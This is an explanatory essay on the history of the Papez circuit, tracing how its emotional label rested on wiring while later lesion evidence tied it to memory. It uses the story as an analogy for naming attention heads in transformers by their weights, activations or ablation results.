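# The Papez Circuit and the Risk of Naming Neural-Network Circuits by Their Wiring

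## What is the Papez circuit, and what does it mean to say what a circuit does?

The Papez circuit is a loop of brain structures that runs from the hippocampus through the mammillary bodies, the anterior thalamic nuclei and the cingulate cortex, then back to the hippocampus. It is named after the American neuroanatomist James Papez (1883–1958), who argued in a 1937 article, "A Proposed Mechanism of Emotion", that these structures and the fibres between them work together to produce emotion. The article had more than 3,000 citations by the time *Hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate networks for memory and emotion* (Bubb, Kinnavane and Aggleton, 2017) reviewed the loop's anatomy, but by then most of the evidence tied the loop to memory.

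Researchers who study artificial neural networks sometimes do something similar when they say what part of a network does based on the learned weights that connect it to other parts. The comparison with Papez is an analogy, not a finding of either field, so it holds only as far as the details of the two cases match.

### The loop as Papez drew it

Papez's route starts in the hippocampus, a curled ridge of cortex on the inner side of the temporal lobe, behind the temple. Each hemisphere has its own hippocampus and its own copy of the loop. The route's fibres leave from the subiculum, a strip along the edge of the hippocampus, and gather into the fornix, a bundle that arches up and forward under the middle of the brain and then turns down towards its base.

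There they reach the mammillary bodies, two small round swellings on the brain's underside. Duke University's *Anatomy of the Limbic Forebrain* places them in the posterior hypothalamus. Papez thought about emotion partly because the hypothalamus influences emotional expression.

The mammillothalamic tract leads from the mammillary bodies up to the anterior thalamic nuclei, a group of cell clusters at the front of the thalamus, the large mass of grey matter near the centre of the brain. It runs one way only, and almost every neuron in the mammillary bodies probably contributes a fibre to it. Bubb and colleagues point out that it is the only pathway in Papez's loop that belongs to the loop alone, since all the others also carry fibres to other places.

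Fibres from the anterior thalamic nuclei then run to the cingulate cortex, a long fold on the inner face of each hemisphere that curves over the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. Many of them travel in the cingulum, a white-matter bundle that follows the fold. The cingulum also carries fibres from the cingulate cortex around the back of the corpus callosum and down into the temporal lobe. Most of these end in the parahippocampal region, the cortex next to the hippocampus. This region projects into the hippocampus, completing the loop.

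Papez proposed that the emotive process was "built up in the hippocampal formation" and then passed along this route, station by station, to the cingulate cortex. Later tracing studies confirmed that the pathways exist but found return fibres on most of them and shortcuts past some of the stations.

The loop has since been called the Delay and Brion circuit, the medial limbic system and the extended hippocampal system, among other names. Bubb and colleagues prefer "hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate network". These names all record where the loop is or who described it, whereas the title of the 1937 article said what it was for.

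### Connection, activity and removal

Someone who says that structure A "is part of the memory circuit" may mean that A connects to B, a structure with a known role in memory. Or they may mean that A and B are active together while an animal remembers something, or that memory suffers when A is gone. These are different claims, and researchers support them by different methods. They are easy to confuse because in a simple machine all three would often be true.

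Methods for showing that one brain structure connects to another differ in how much they reveal. *Historical trends in neuroanatomical tract-tracing techniques* (Kobayashi, Matsui and Nishii, 2025) defines tract tracing as the analysis of where a neural pathway begins, what course it takes and where it ends. In Papez's day, the more specific methods relied on degeneration. An anatomist damaged a structure, waited for the fibres that had lost their cell bodies to degenerate, and stained the remains. The Marchi method, for instance, showed the breakdown of myelin, the fatty sheath around many fibres, as black granules. It missed fibres without myelin, and it could miss the last stretch before the target, where fibres lose their sheath and branch. Since the 1970s, researchers have had tracers that living neurons carry along their own fibres, either forwards from the cell body or backwards from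 the far end. These show direction as well as route. Researchers cannot use them in people, however, and Bubb and colleagues call knowledge of the human loop "superficial" for that reason. Dissection can show that a bundle of fibres lies between two places, but not which way its signals run.

Claims about activity are based on recordings, made with electrodes that detect neurons firing or scanners that track changes in blood flow. If activity in A rises and falls with what the animal is doing, A has some relation to the behaviour. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) treats this as the typical first step in assigning a function to a region and classes the result as a correlation. To show cause, researchers have to interfere with the region and find that behaviour changes.

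The oldest way to interfere is the lesion, which is accidental or deliberate damage to a brain structure or tract. Researchers use the effects of the damage to infer what that structure or tract does. In people, the damage comes from strokes and injuries, which almost never follow the borders between brain areas. In animals, an experimenter can suck out tissue, which tends to cut fibres passing through it, or inject a toxin that kills cell bodies but spares those fibres. A drug such as muscimol silences a small region for a few hours. The most persuasive evidence is a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs one ability but not another, and damage to a second area does the reverse.

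Lesion studies provide evidence that a brain area is necessary for a function, which recordings do not. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, which applies lesion logic to an artificial system, gives this as the reason lesion studies still have such authority. However, *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls patient studies only quasi-experimental, since something may already have been wrong before the damage, such as an unnoticed small stroke.

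A lesion can also serve more than one purpose. An anatomist may make a cut and examine the fibres with a Marchi stain, while a psychologist may make exactly the same cut to test how it affects an animal's memory, but neither result establishes the other.

### The same claims in a transformer

Researchers can make all these claims about artificial networks too, and they have much better access to the inner workings. The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96), and at the end the model computes a score for every token that might come next.

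A running vector for each token connects the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every component reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream does no processing itself, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added.

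Some components, the MLP blocks, work on one token's vector at a time. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes how heavily to draw on each earlier token, and on the current one, and copies transformed information from them into the current token's stream. In symbols, a head adds this at position i:

h(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at token j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to token j. The matrix W_V determines what the head reads, and W_O determines how it writes the result.

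W_V and W_O are weights, numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The values of x and A are activations, which the model computes anew for each input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it. Activations would then be the contents of memory during a single run.

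Weights therefore correspond to anatomy in the brain, and activations correspond to recordings, though the match is not perfect. A researcher with access to a model can read every weight exactly, which no anatomist can do for the fibres of a brain. But the mere existence of a connection means very little in a transformer. Each component writes into a channel that all later layers can read, so a path exists from every earlier layer to every later one. Pairs of components differ in how strongly the later one picks up what the earlier one wrote, and calculating this from the weights takes some matrix algebra.

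*Causal Abstraction* (2023) explicitly compares lesions to ablation, which means removing a component's contribution to a neural network and seeing what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two common ways to ablate an attention head. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a body of text, which lowers the risk of pushing the model into states that never occur in normal use.

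*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how zero ablation and mean ablation differ. The head's output on input x is a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average output and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on x. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). In both cases, the effect is the intact model's score minus the ablated model's score.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports knocking out five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. These were the heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation cut the GSM8K score by 40.6% and mean ablation by 36.3%, while general performance fell by about 1% either way. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6%, with a spread nearly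 as large as the drop. Neuropsychologists look for the same selective pattern in patients, but they have no control group with random lesions.

An ablation has to be made at the right point in the model. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found that zeroing outputs after the model has mixed its attention heads gives results almost unrelated to those from zeroing one head before the mixing.

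### A part that is connected, active and dispensable

An invented model shows how one of the claims can be true while another is false. The model must finish the sentence "Ada Jones came early, and we were glad to see Ada" with the surname. Two heads, P and Q, attend to "Jones" and write it into the residual stream at the last token. P adds 3 to the score for "Jones" and Q adds 2. Other parts of the model give the next-best candidate, "Smith", a score of 1, so "Jones" wins by 5 to 1.

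Head Q has a strong connection to the answer, which anyone could find in the weights. It is also active on this sentence and attends to the right word. But when its output is set to zero, "Jones" still wins by 3 to 1, and the model gives the same answer. A researcher who worked from the weights might have called Q a surname-copying head, and the activations would have supported the name. The name would correctly describe what Q writes, but the model does not depend on Q to get the surname right.

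The result depends on how the researcher runs the test. "Jones" stays ahead by 2 to 1 without P and by 3 to 1 without Q, so neither head is necessary by itself, but without both of them "Smith" wins by 1 to 0. If the researcher measures the margin instead of the answer, Q does matter, because removing it halves the lead from 4 to 2. But if Q adds 1.5 to "Jones" on average across all sorts of text, mean ablation, which replaces Q's contribution with that average, reduces the lead by only 0.5.

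Some parts of the brain resemble Q, including the anterior cingulate region, the front part of the cingulate station in Papez's loop. Recordings from this region show activity related to long-term memory, but Bubb and colleagues note that damage to it does not cause anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

The hippocampus, too, can be active during a task that animals can learn without it. In eyeblink conditioning, an animal learns to blink at a signal, such as a tone, that comes before a stimulus to the eye. *The little brain and the seahorse* describes hippocampal neurons that at first fire around the time of the eye stimulus. As the animal learns, their firing shifts to the signal, in parallel with the blink. Animals can learn the simplest form of this task without a hippocampus, even though anyone watching those neurons would think they were learning it.

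That last statement needs a qualification. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *Reevaluating the Role of the Hippocampus in Delay Eyeblink Conditioning*, damaged or silenced part of the hippocampus in guinea pigs and varied the loudness of the tone. They found no significant deficit with a loud tone, but with a soft tone the animals with hippocampal damage learned more slowly. A finding that a region is "not necessary" therefore applies only to the task and difficulty tested.

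The best-known dispute of this sort outside the loop concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a patch of cortex towards the back of the brain. Its neurons track the build-up of evidence while a monkey decides which way a field of dots is moving. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites an experiment in which silencing them had no effect on those decisions, although other experiments found that silencing LIP did bias free choices between targets. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* calls the evidence from such interventions mixed, and as its title indicates, an effect might be hard to see because the brain compensates for it. On a cautious reading, neither the recordings nor the first silencing experiment to find no effect settled whether monkeys need LIP for the task.

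Some experiments now test directly which signals help to cause a choice and which only accompany it. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes one in which the experimenters recorded from the visual cortex of four macaques before and after silencing neurons there.

Kadem and Zheng describe transformer heads with high average attention that researchers could remove with negligible effect, while some heads that looked minor proved critical.

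Even a clean removal result is usually not enough to justify a circuit's name. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, which compares neuroscience with the study of artificial networks, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that behaviour depends on a component, but the same drop in performance may fit several accounts of what the component does. Memory might fail without A because A stores something, or because B cannot work without a steady input from A. "Mechanism of emotion" and "surname-copying head" both describe roles, so passing a removal test is necessary to support these names but does not prove them correct.

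Papez worked mainly from anatomy, so he had to judge how far evidence of connection can stand in for evidence from removal. Anyone who reads a network's weights has to make the same judgement. It would be very convenient if evidence of connection were mostly enough. An anatomist can trace a pathway in a monkey that no surgeon would cut in a healthy person, and a model's weights are the same for every input, whereas an ablation shows only what happens on the inputs that someone tested.

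## How did Papez get from anatomy to emotion?

Papez never did research on emotion, as Dębiec and LeDoux note in their short biography, *Papez, James Wenceslas*. He was an anatomist at Cornell University who had described the thalamus in turtles, armadillos and monkeys. His 1937 article was a review in which he used fibre pathways to join findings already published by physiologists and neurologists into a single mechanism. Several findings came from animals and patients with brain damage, so he had some causal evidence. But each case concerned one region or another, and his only evidence that the regions formed a loop was anatomical.

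### The theory Papez started from

In 1884 William James argued that an emotion is the feeling of a bodily response, so trembling comes first and fear is the feeling of it. The Danish anatomist Carl Lange independently argued the same a year later. People had long assumed the reverse, that feelings cause bodily responses and someone trembles because they feel afraid.

Walter Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, thought that changes in the body could not produce feelings. He argued that changes in the heart and gut are too slow to do so, and too similar in fear, anger and joy to explain why these feel different. Patients with severed spinal cords also still had emotional reactions, although their brains had lost much of their contact with the body. Cannon and his colleague Philip Bard proposed that the hypothalamus receives signals about an event, then sends signals down to the body to produce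 the emotional response and up to the cortex to produce the feeling. The neurologist Charles Dana, drawing on the symptoms of people with brain damage, also stressed the cortex's role in conscious feeling.

If the hypothalamus sends signals to the cortex, some set of fibres must carry them to a particular place. Papez set out to identify those fibres and trace where they went.

### The argument, step by step

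Papez began by dividing emotion into expression, which is a way of acting, and experience, which is a way of feeling. In people, one can occur without the other, so he thought they might depend on different parts of the brain.

For the expression of emotion, Papez relied on Bard's 1928 report, which described how cats behaved after surgeons cut off more and more of the brain from the rest. Cats without a cortex still had fits of rage, which physiologists called "sham rage". According to teaching material from Columbia University, harmless stimuli set off the rage, it stopped soon after the stimulus did, and it had no target, so some cats bit themselves. As Bard cut further back, the cats kept producing a coordinated rage response until a cut disconnected the posterior hypothalamus.

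This is good evidence of its kind, because if a behaviour survives one cut and disappears at the next, something between the two cuts must be necessary for it, at least in animals in that condition. The experiment located the expression of rage in or near the posterior hypothalamus, and Papez accepted that.

Emotional experience was harder to study than expression, because nobody could find out what a cat without a cortex felt, if it felt anything. Papez assumed, as most of his contemporaries did, that conscious feeling needs the cortex. He therefore placed expression in the hypothalamus and experience in the cortex, and he needed a connection between them.

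The mammillary bodies seemed to provide a route to the cortex for the signals that Cannon and Bard had in mind. They belong to the region that Bard had identified with his cuts, and fibres run from them through the anterior thalamic nuclei to the cingulate cortex. If the signals took this route, they would arrive in the cingulate cortex.

Papez therefore proposed that people experience emotion in the cingulate cortex. He described it as the receiving area for signals that start in the hypothalamus, just as the visual cortex is for signals that start in the retina. From there, the emotional process would spread to other parts of the cortex and give "emotional coloring" to their activity.

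He fitted this into a larger plan of the brain, in which signals from the sense organs divide into three streams at the thalamus. Suppose a dog barks behind someone. The "stream of movement" runs to motor regions below the cortex, and the person jumps. The "stream of thought" runs to the lateral cortex, on the outer side of the hemisphere, and the person recognises the noise as a bark. The "stream of feeling" runs to the hypothalamus and on to the cingulate cortex, and the person feels afraid.

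The person may also feel afraid the next day just from thinking about the dog. To explain how mental activity could start an emotion without a bark, Papez proposed a second route, which closed the loop. Activity began in the lateral cortex and passed to the cingulate cortex, then to the hippocampus, and from there through the fornix to the mammillary bodies.

Papez's own summary was more guarded than the name "Papez circuit" suggests. He wrote that the structures and their connections form "a harmonious mechanism which may elaborate the functions of central emotion" (quoted at the start of *The limbic system*, Rajmohan and Mohandas, 2007). By "central emotion" he meant the feeling and the brain processes behind it, and he added that the mechanism might also take part in emotional expression.

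### How much of the work the wiring did

Papez had evidence beyond wiring for some stations of the loop but almost none for others, least of all the anterior thalamic nuclei. According to Dębiec and LeDoux, he included these nuclei because they connected the mammillary bodies to the cingulate cortex. He had no patient or animal whose emotions had changed after damage to these nuclei alone. The emotional role he gave them was a wiring-based label, meaning a name for a component's function that someone infers from its connections before anyone tests its causal role.

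Papez extended the label "emotion" from the hypothalamus, which had a known role in emotional expression, to one structure after another along the connecting fibres. At each step he assumed that the signals in those fibres had to do with emotion, but the anatomy showed only that signals could pass between the structures.

The comparison with vision makes this problem easy to miss. Physiologists know that the fibres from the eye carry visual signals because the retina responds to light, and because damage to the visual cortex causes blindness in the matching part of the visual field. Papez had no independent knowledge of what the mammillary bodies send to the thalamus. The hypothalamus also regulates hunger, body temperature and sleep, so a tract leaving it could serve any of these functions, or something else.

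Bard's experiment fits the loop less well than it first appears to. *Imaging the neural circuitry and chemical control of aggressive motivation* records that emotional expression persisted after Bard had removed the cortex, which includes the cingulate cortex, and the anterior thalamus. On this account, the animals lacked at least two of the loop's stations and could still fly into a rage. This is consistent with Papez's proposal, which gave the cingulate cortex a role in feeling and left the expression of rage to the hypothalamus. But it means that Papez's best experimental evidence was of emotional behaviour that doesn't require an intact loop. He thought the loop was mainly for feeling, which nobody could observe in a cat.

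Connection with the hypothalamus was a large part of Papez's case for the structures he included, yet he left out the amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster of cell groups in front of the hippocampus. He mentioned it in the article and knew that its fibres reach the hypothalamus. The National Library of Medicine's *The Papez Memorabilia* (1982), an interview with his former student Glenn Russell, describes the omission as one of the article's few errors, but adds that nobody then knew what the amygdala did. That is fair to Papez, but it also shows how little the wiring could establish about which structures were involved in emotion. Both the amygdala and the anterior thalamic nuclei had suitable connections, and it was the amygdala that later experimenters tied to emotion.

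Even the wiring was less certain than a diagram of the loop suggests. Russell remembered Papez telling students to build an idea on known anatomy and to use all of it, and he thought Papez had written the 1937 article that way. Dębiec and LeDoux partly disagree. They call some of the connections "purely speculative", because no method of the time could reveal the brain's detailed wiring, but they add that most of the pathways turned out to exist. Russell's account is weak evidence on this point because, although he was Papez's graduate student from 1947 to 1951, he never heard him discuss the article and learned about it only after he had left. Papez seems to have combined well-known tracts with some educated guesses, and to have guessed much better about anatomy than about function.

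### The evidence from damage

Papez's evidence about the cingulate cortex came from patients. Some had tumours that pressed on it, often growing in or near the corpus callosum just below, and others had blockages in the arteries that supply it. Their doctors reported irritability, euphoria and depression.

These cases are causal evidence, but very imprecise. A tumour in the midline can press on both hemispheres, raise the pressure inside the skull and damage the frontal lobes next to the cingulate cortex. The region's main artery also supplies much of the inner surface of the frontal lobe. To link the symptoms to the cingulate cortex specifically, Papez would have needed to compare these patients with others who had tumours of similar size elsewhere but no change in emotion.

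Papez's evidence for the mammillary bodies came from Stephen Ranson, who ran a large neurological laboratory at Northwestern University. Ranson had damaged the region around the mammillary bodies in monkeys, and the animals became tame and emotionally unresponsive. This seems to be the best evidence for any single station, because Ranson chose where to make the damage. But his lesions also included tissue surrounding the mammillary bodies, and fibres with other destinations run through that area. The monkeys may also have seemed tame only because they were drowsy. Ranson published *Somnolence Caused by Hypothalamic Lesions in the Monkey* in 1939, and a drowsy animal will show little fear or anger even if its emotions are unaffected.

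Russell described "bitter battles" between Papez and Ranson over the 1937 article, which Russell thought contradicted Ranson's beliefs about the hypothalamus. Most of the anatomists sided with Ranson, and Papez stopped going to their meetings.

Papez's strangest argument, the one for the hippocampus, came from rabies. The disease makes people irritable, sleepless and overresponsive to all sorts of stimuli, with bouts of intense fear and rage. For decades, pathologists diagnosed it by looking in victims' brains for Negri bodies, small inclusions inside neurons. As Henry and Murphy (2017) explain in *Etymologia*, these consist of viral proteins and RNA, though Adelchi Negri, who first described them in 1903, mistook them for a parasite. Papez noted that they occurred mainly in the hippocampus and took this as evidence that the hippocampus was involved in emotion.

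A Negri body shows that the virus has been in a cell, but not that the cell has stopped working or works differently from its neighbours. Papez himself quoted a caution that cells with Negri bodies were no more degenerated than cells without them. If so, Negri bodies were a poor guide to where the disease did harm, and the fear and rage could have come from any part of the brain that the virus had reached.

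The inclusions also appeared outside the hippocampus. *The Ætiology of Hydrophobia* (1910), a short notice in the medical press, already listed two favoured sites: the "horn of Ammon", an old name for the main part of the hippocampus, and the Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum. By Papez's reasoning, the cerebellum was about as likely to be an organ of rage. But physicians associated the cerebellum with movement, and it was not on the route he had drawn. The hippocampus looked important because of the anatomy, since the pathology was consistent with at least two sites.

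Another difficulty is that emotion changed in opposite ways across the cases. In rabies, disease in the hippocampus went with too much emotion. In Ranson's monkeys, damage near the mammillary bodies went with too little. In the patients with tumours, pressure on the cingulate cortex went with euphoria in some and depression in others. Papez could have answered that an infection may excite neurons while a lesion destroys them, and that a tumour may do either. This is reasonable, but it leaves very few results that would have counted against him. As Dębiec and LeDoux point out, he also never specified what he meant by "emotion", so sleeplessness, tameness and a cheerful mood could all count as support.

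A better test would have cut the loop without damaging its surroundings. The mammillothalamic tract was the obvious place to cut, since it is the only pathway that belongs solely to the loop. If people and animals need the loop to have feelings, a small cut there should blunt those feelings, while an equally small cut in a neighbouring tract should not. Papez relied instead on three cases in which the damage affected one station and whatever lay next to it, so even together they could not test the connections between the stations.

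Papez presented his idea as a hypothesis, writing that "any such doctrine will have to stand the test of experimental and clinical experience". He had some suggestive evidence and good reason to publish it. The problem came later, when textbooks named the loop after its proposed function before anyone had tested it.

### The experiment Papez probably never did

Some later accounts give the theory a much stronger experimental basis than it had. According to the plain-language digest published with *Dismantling the Papez circuit for memory in rats* (Vann, 2013), Papez injected rabies virus into the hippocampus in 1937 and discovered the circuit by following the virus through the brain. In another version, the animal was a cat. Other accounts credit him with an experiment on aggression in rats.

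Very probably none of this happened. Papez based the rabies passage in his 1937 article on published pathology, and an injection experiment would be hard to reconcile with his biographers' statement that he did no research on emotion. Dębiec and LeDoux call the article "largely a product of speculative thinking". Russell fondly called it "armchair science". He thought no major journal would have accepted it in 1982, and he was sorry that people no longer wrote like that.

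A rumour about how Papez came to write the article also suggests that it didn't come from an experiment, since nobody who tells the story mentions one. Papez supposedly heard that an American foundation had given a large sum to a British laboratory to study emotion, and was annoyed that the plan seemed to ignore what was already known. He is said to have written the article in a few days, though this may be an exaggeration, because Russell remembered that he hated writing and found it painful.

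The injection story probably grew out of the Negri bodies. An account that mentions rabies, the hippocampus and a circuit is easy to misremember as describing a tracing study, especially since neuroscientists now use rabies virus to trace pathways. That method came decades after 1937. The virus also moves mainly from an infected neuron back to the neurons that send signals to it, so from the hippocampus it would tend to travel backwards around Papez's loop.

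Smaller slips of the same kind are common. The article on aggressive motivation that reports Bard's results describes his animals as dogs, but his 1928 report describes cats. The article also states that Papez proposed his circuit "from experimental and clinical studies", which is true if it means other people's studies but is easily read as meaning his own.

The myth matters because it makes the theory look better tested than it was. Even if the experiment had happened, it would not have helped Papez much. A virus that spread from the hippocampus to the mammillary bodies would have shown that the two are connected, which he already believed. To learn anything about fear or rage, he would also have had to watch how the animals behaved, then separate the effects of infection in the loop from the effects of infection elsewhere.

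### Jakob's earlier proposal

Christfried Jakob, a Bavarian neuropathologist who worked in Buenos Aires, connected these structures with emotion before Papez did. In 1907 and 1908 he described a "visceral brain" that played a part in emotion and in controlling the internal organs. *The Cortico-Limbo-Thalamo-Cortical Circuits* (2023) names him before Papez among those who treated the limbic structures as one system that links perception and action to emotion.

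Jakob had more direct evidence for his anatomy. He made lesions in dogs and apes and traced the fibres that degenerated, and he studied human brains with degenerative disease. Few people noticed his work, and the idea became famous under Papez's name. Papez's article drew little interest until 1949, when the physician Paul MacLean revised its proposal into what became the theory of the limbic system.

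Jakob's lesions are independent evidence for Papez's claim that the structures are connected, but Jakob adds much less support for the claim about emotion. Two anatomists who see a ring of structures attached to the hypothalamus may well both think it is involved in emotion, and their agreement doesn't test that idea.

### What doctors already knew about memory

By 1937, evidence from Korsakoff's syndrome also pointed to a different function. The syndrome is a severe loss of memory that mostly affects chronic alcoholics who lack thiamine (vitamin B1). Patients can often hold a sensible conversation and then forget it within minutes. The German psychiatrist Hans Gudden reported in 1896 that the mammillary bodies had degenerated in alcoholic patients with disorders of this kind. In 1928 the Austrian neurologist Eduard Gamper examined another series of brains, found the mammillary bodies consistently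 damaged, and argued that this damage was central to the memory loss.

In 1900 the Russian neurologist Vladimir Bekhterev described a patient with a serious memory disorder whose brain had damage on the inner side of both temporal lobes, where the hippocampus lies. This suggested that the hippocampus might be involved in memory, but it was a single case, and few researchers held that view for the next half century. Many still thought the hippocampus served the sense of smell.

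None of this was strong evidence. Alcoholism and thiamine deficiency also damage other parts of the brain, including parts of the thalamus close to Papez's route, and none of Gamper's patients had damage to the mammillary bodies alone. But the evidence from Ranson's monkeys, which suggested a role in emotion rather than memory, had the same weakness, because their damage also extended beyond the mammillary bodies.

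The anatomy alone could not show whether the loop served emotion or memory. Papez approached it from the hypothalamus, with Cannon and Bard's theory of emotion in mind, so he saw the mammillary bodies as the place where emotion starts its way up to the cortex. Someone who started from Gamper's patients could have followed the same tracts and published the result as a proposed mechanism of memory.

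## What did damage to the loop do to emotion and to memory?

In the decades after 1937, damage to the loop repeatedly impaired memory but gave little support to Papez's idea about emotion. The loop still kept its emotional label, largely because Paul MacLean made it part of a broader theory that evidence from structures outside the loop could support.

### MacLean's limbic system

MacLean came to Boston in 1946 and studied epileptic patients, some of whom had peculiar mixtures of emotions and bodily sensations. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of electrical brain stimulation, this inspired him to extend Papez's mechanism into a full theory of emotion. Like Papez, he placed the expression of emotion in the hypothalamus and conscious feeling in the cortex, but he gave the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, a role alongside the cingulate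 cortex. Both have many connections with lower regions that regulate the internal organs. MacLean called the whole arrangement the "visceral brain", a name Jakob had also used.

In 1952 MacLean introduced the term "limbic system". "Limbic" comes from the Latin for "border", and the French surgeon Paul Broca had used it in 1878 for the rim of cortex that includes the cingulate and parahippocampal gyri. MacLean's system included this rim, the other stations of Papez's circuit, the amygdala and several other structures. He thought it was an old mammalian brain that served animal urges, while the newer neocortex handled intellect. *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* cites later findings that make this division less clear, since emotion contributes to social decisions and limbic structures take part in many other functions.

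MacLean's wider idea, the limbic system, was harder to test than Papez's loop. If damage to the amygdala changed emotion, that could now count as evidence for the limbic system, and it was easy to count it as evidence for Papez's loop too, although the amygdala was never part of the loop. Rajmohan and Mohandas concede that nobody has proved the limbic system empirically, but they still consider it useful for explaining what the brain does.

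By 1948, Paul Yakovlev had proposed a rival circuit for emotion that joined the amygdala to the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula, the front of the temporal lobe and the dorsomedial nucleus of the thalamus. None of these structures is part of Papez's circuit.

### The amygdala

In the late 1930s, Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed both temporal lobes from monkeys. The animals became docile and lost their fear, put inedible objects in their mouths and made indiscriminate sexual advances. *The Network Systems Underlying Emotions* calls this the first evidence that the limbic system handles emotion. But the surgery had removed the amygdala, the hippocampus and much other cortex, so a supporter of Papez could attribute the tameness to the loss of the hippocampus.

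Karl Pribram, Bucy's first neurosurgery resident, tried to find out which part of the temporal lobe was responsible. He recalls in *What makes humanity humane* that removing the amygdala dramatically changed fighting, fleeing, feeding and sex, while removing any other part of the lobe did not. The hippocampus is in the temporal lobe, so this result is direct evidence against the emotional role that Papez gave it. Because Pribram's group removed neighbouring tissue too, they had a comparison that Papez's clinical cases lacked.

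Pribram later directed the Yerkes primate laboratory in Florida. *A little history goes a long way* describes how researchers there made lesions throughout the cortex and in the amygdala, then gave each animal tasks designed to test a particular hypothesis. In 1956 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz reported that monkeys without an amygdala were slower to learn to avoid an electric shock. This finding linked the tameness to a failure to learn what is dangerous. *Understanding Emotions* describes such monkeys approaching snakes again after being bitten.

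Other parts of the Klüver–Bucy syndrome had different causes. According to *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors*, monkeys that lost only the lower outer part of the temporal lobe had trouble learning to tell new objects apart by sight, but did not become tame or put things in their mouths.

Papez wrote in 1937 that the function of the amygdala was unknown. Twenty years later, there was better evidence that the amygdala had a role in emotion than there was for any part of his loop, although its exact role was still debated. Pribram thought that the animals' instincts changed because they no longer processed familiarity normally.

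### The hippocampus

The best-known evidence about the hippocampus came from surgery on people. William Scoville, a neurosurgeon in Connecticut, removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a series of patients, mostly to try to relieve severe psychosis. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes ten of these patients, nearly all of whom the psychologist Brenda Milner had examined for memory loss.

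H.M. (Henry Molaison) was the only patient who was not a psychiatric case. He had epilepsy so severe that he could not work, and Scoville operated on him in September 1953. When Milner tested him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and did not remember a conversation he had just had outside the room. Another patient, a doctor known as D.C., drew a dog and an elephant for her and half an hour later did not recognise the drawings as his own.

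Their intelligence had survived. Five patients had both an IQ and a "memory quotient", which uses a similar scale with an average of about 100:

| Patient | Tissue removed, measured from the tip of the temporal lobe | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Both sides, 8 cm | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | Both sides, 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 |
| M.R. | Both sides, 5 cm | 123 | 81 |
| I.S. | Both sides, 4 cm, sparing the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |
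| E.G. | One side only, 9 cm | 93 | 90 |

All eight patients with hippocampal damage on both sides had lasting memory loss. I.S., who lost the amygdala on both sides but kept the hippocampus, had none. E.G. lost a large part of one hippocampus and recovered within months, which suggests that one hippocampus is enough for these tests.

Several of these patients changed emotionally. D.C. had been violent and became friendly, and a woman with manic depression became more even-tempered. But both had lost the amygdala as well as part of the hippocampus. I.S. had the best psychiatric result in the series, with no more hallucinations or depression and "increased gentleness", even though her hippocampus was intact. On this evidence, the memory loss required damage to the hippocampus, but the emotional change did not.

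The comparison is weak evidence about emotion because hospital staff judged whether psychotic patients had improved, some patients also had cuts beneath the frontal lobes, and Scoville had accidentally damaged I.S.'s midbrain. H.M. is more informative because he had no psychosis, and Scoville and Milner found no impairment of his personality. They also cite a patient who had marked amnesia after blocked or damaged blood vessels destroyed the hippocampus and nearby cortex on both sides. This patient's amygdala was intact, so amygdala damage did not cause the amnesia.

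The link between the size of the removal and the severity of amnesia was less certain. D.C. forgot as badly as H.M. after a smaller removal, and all the measurements were Scoville's estimates. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* records that Suzanne Corkin and colleagues scanned H.M.'s brain in 1993. They found that the removal extended just over 5 cm and that some of his hippocampus remained.

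Experiments on monkeys briefly suggested that amnesia required damage to the amygdala as well as the hippocampus. In 1978 Mortimer Mishkin reported that monkeys had severe memory loss only when he removed both structures, and he suggested that this combined damage explained H.M.'s amnesia. However, *Quality Controls* points out that the names of these lesions did not match the tissue Mishkin had removed. The surgery also damaged the entorhinal and perirhinal cortex, just below the two structures, and later experiments showed that removing this cortex was enough to impair monkeys on the same test.

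### The fornix, the mammillary bodies and two kinds of remembering

The hippocampus sends signals to many places, so its importance for memory does not show that Papez's route matters. Scoville and Milner saw this difficulty and noted that surgeons had cut the fornix on both sides with little apparent effect beyond a temporary memory problem.

After decades of debate about the fornix, *Hippocampal–anterior thalamic pathways for memory* (Aggleton, O'Mara and colleagues, 2010) reports a clear consensus that damage to it can permanently impair new learning. Much of the evidence comes from people with colloid cysts, benign growths in the fluid-filled third ventricle that can press on the fornix. Removing a cyst can damage the fornix further.

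The largest of these studies tested 38 people after surgery. The few whose fornix was completely severed on both sides had marked memory loss. Across all 38, people with smaller mammillary bodies did worse on recall tests, but mammillary body volume did not consistently predict recognition scores.

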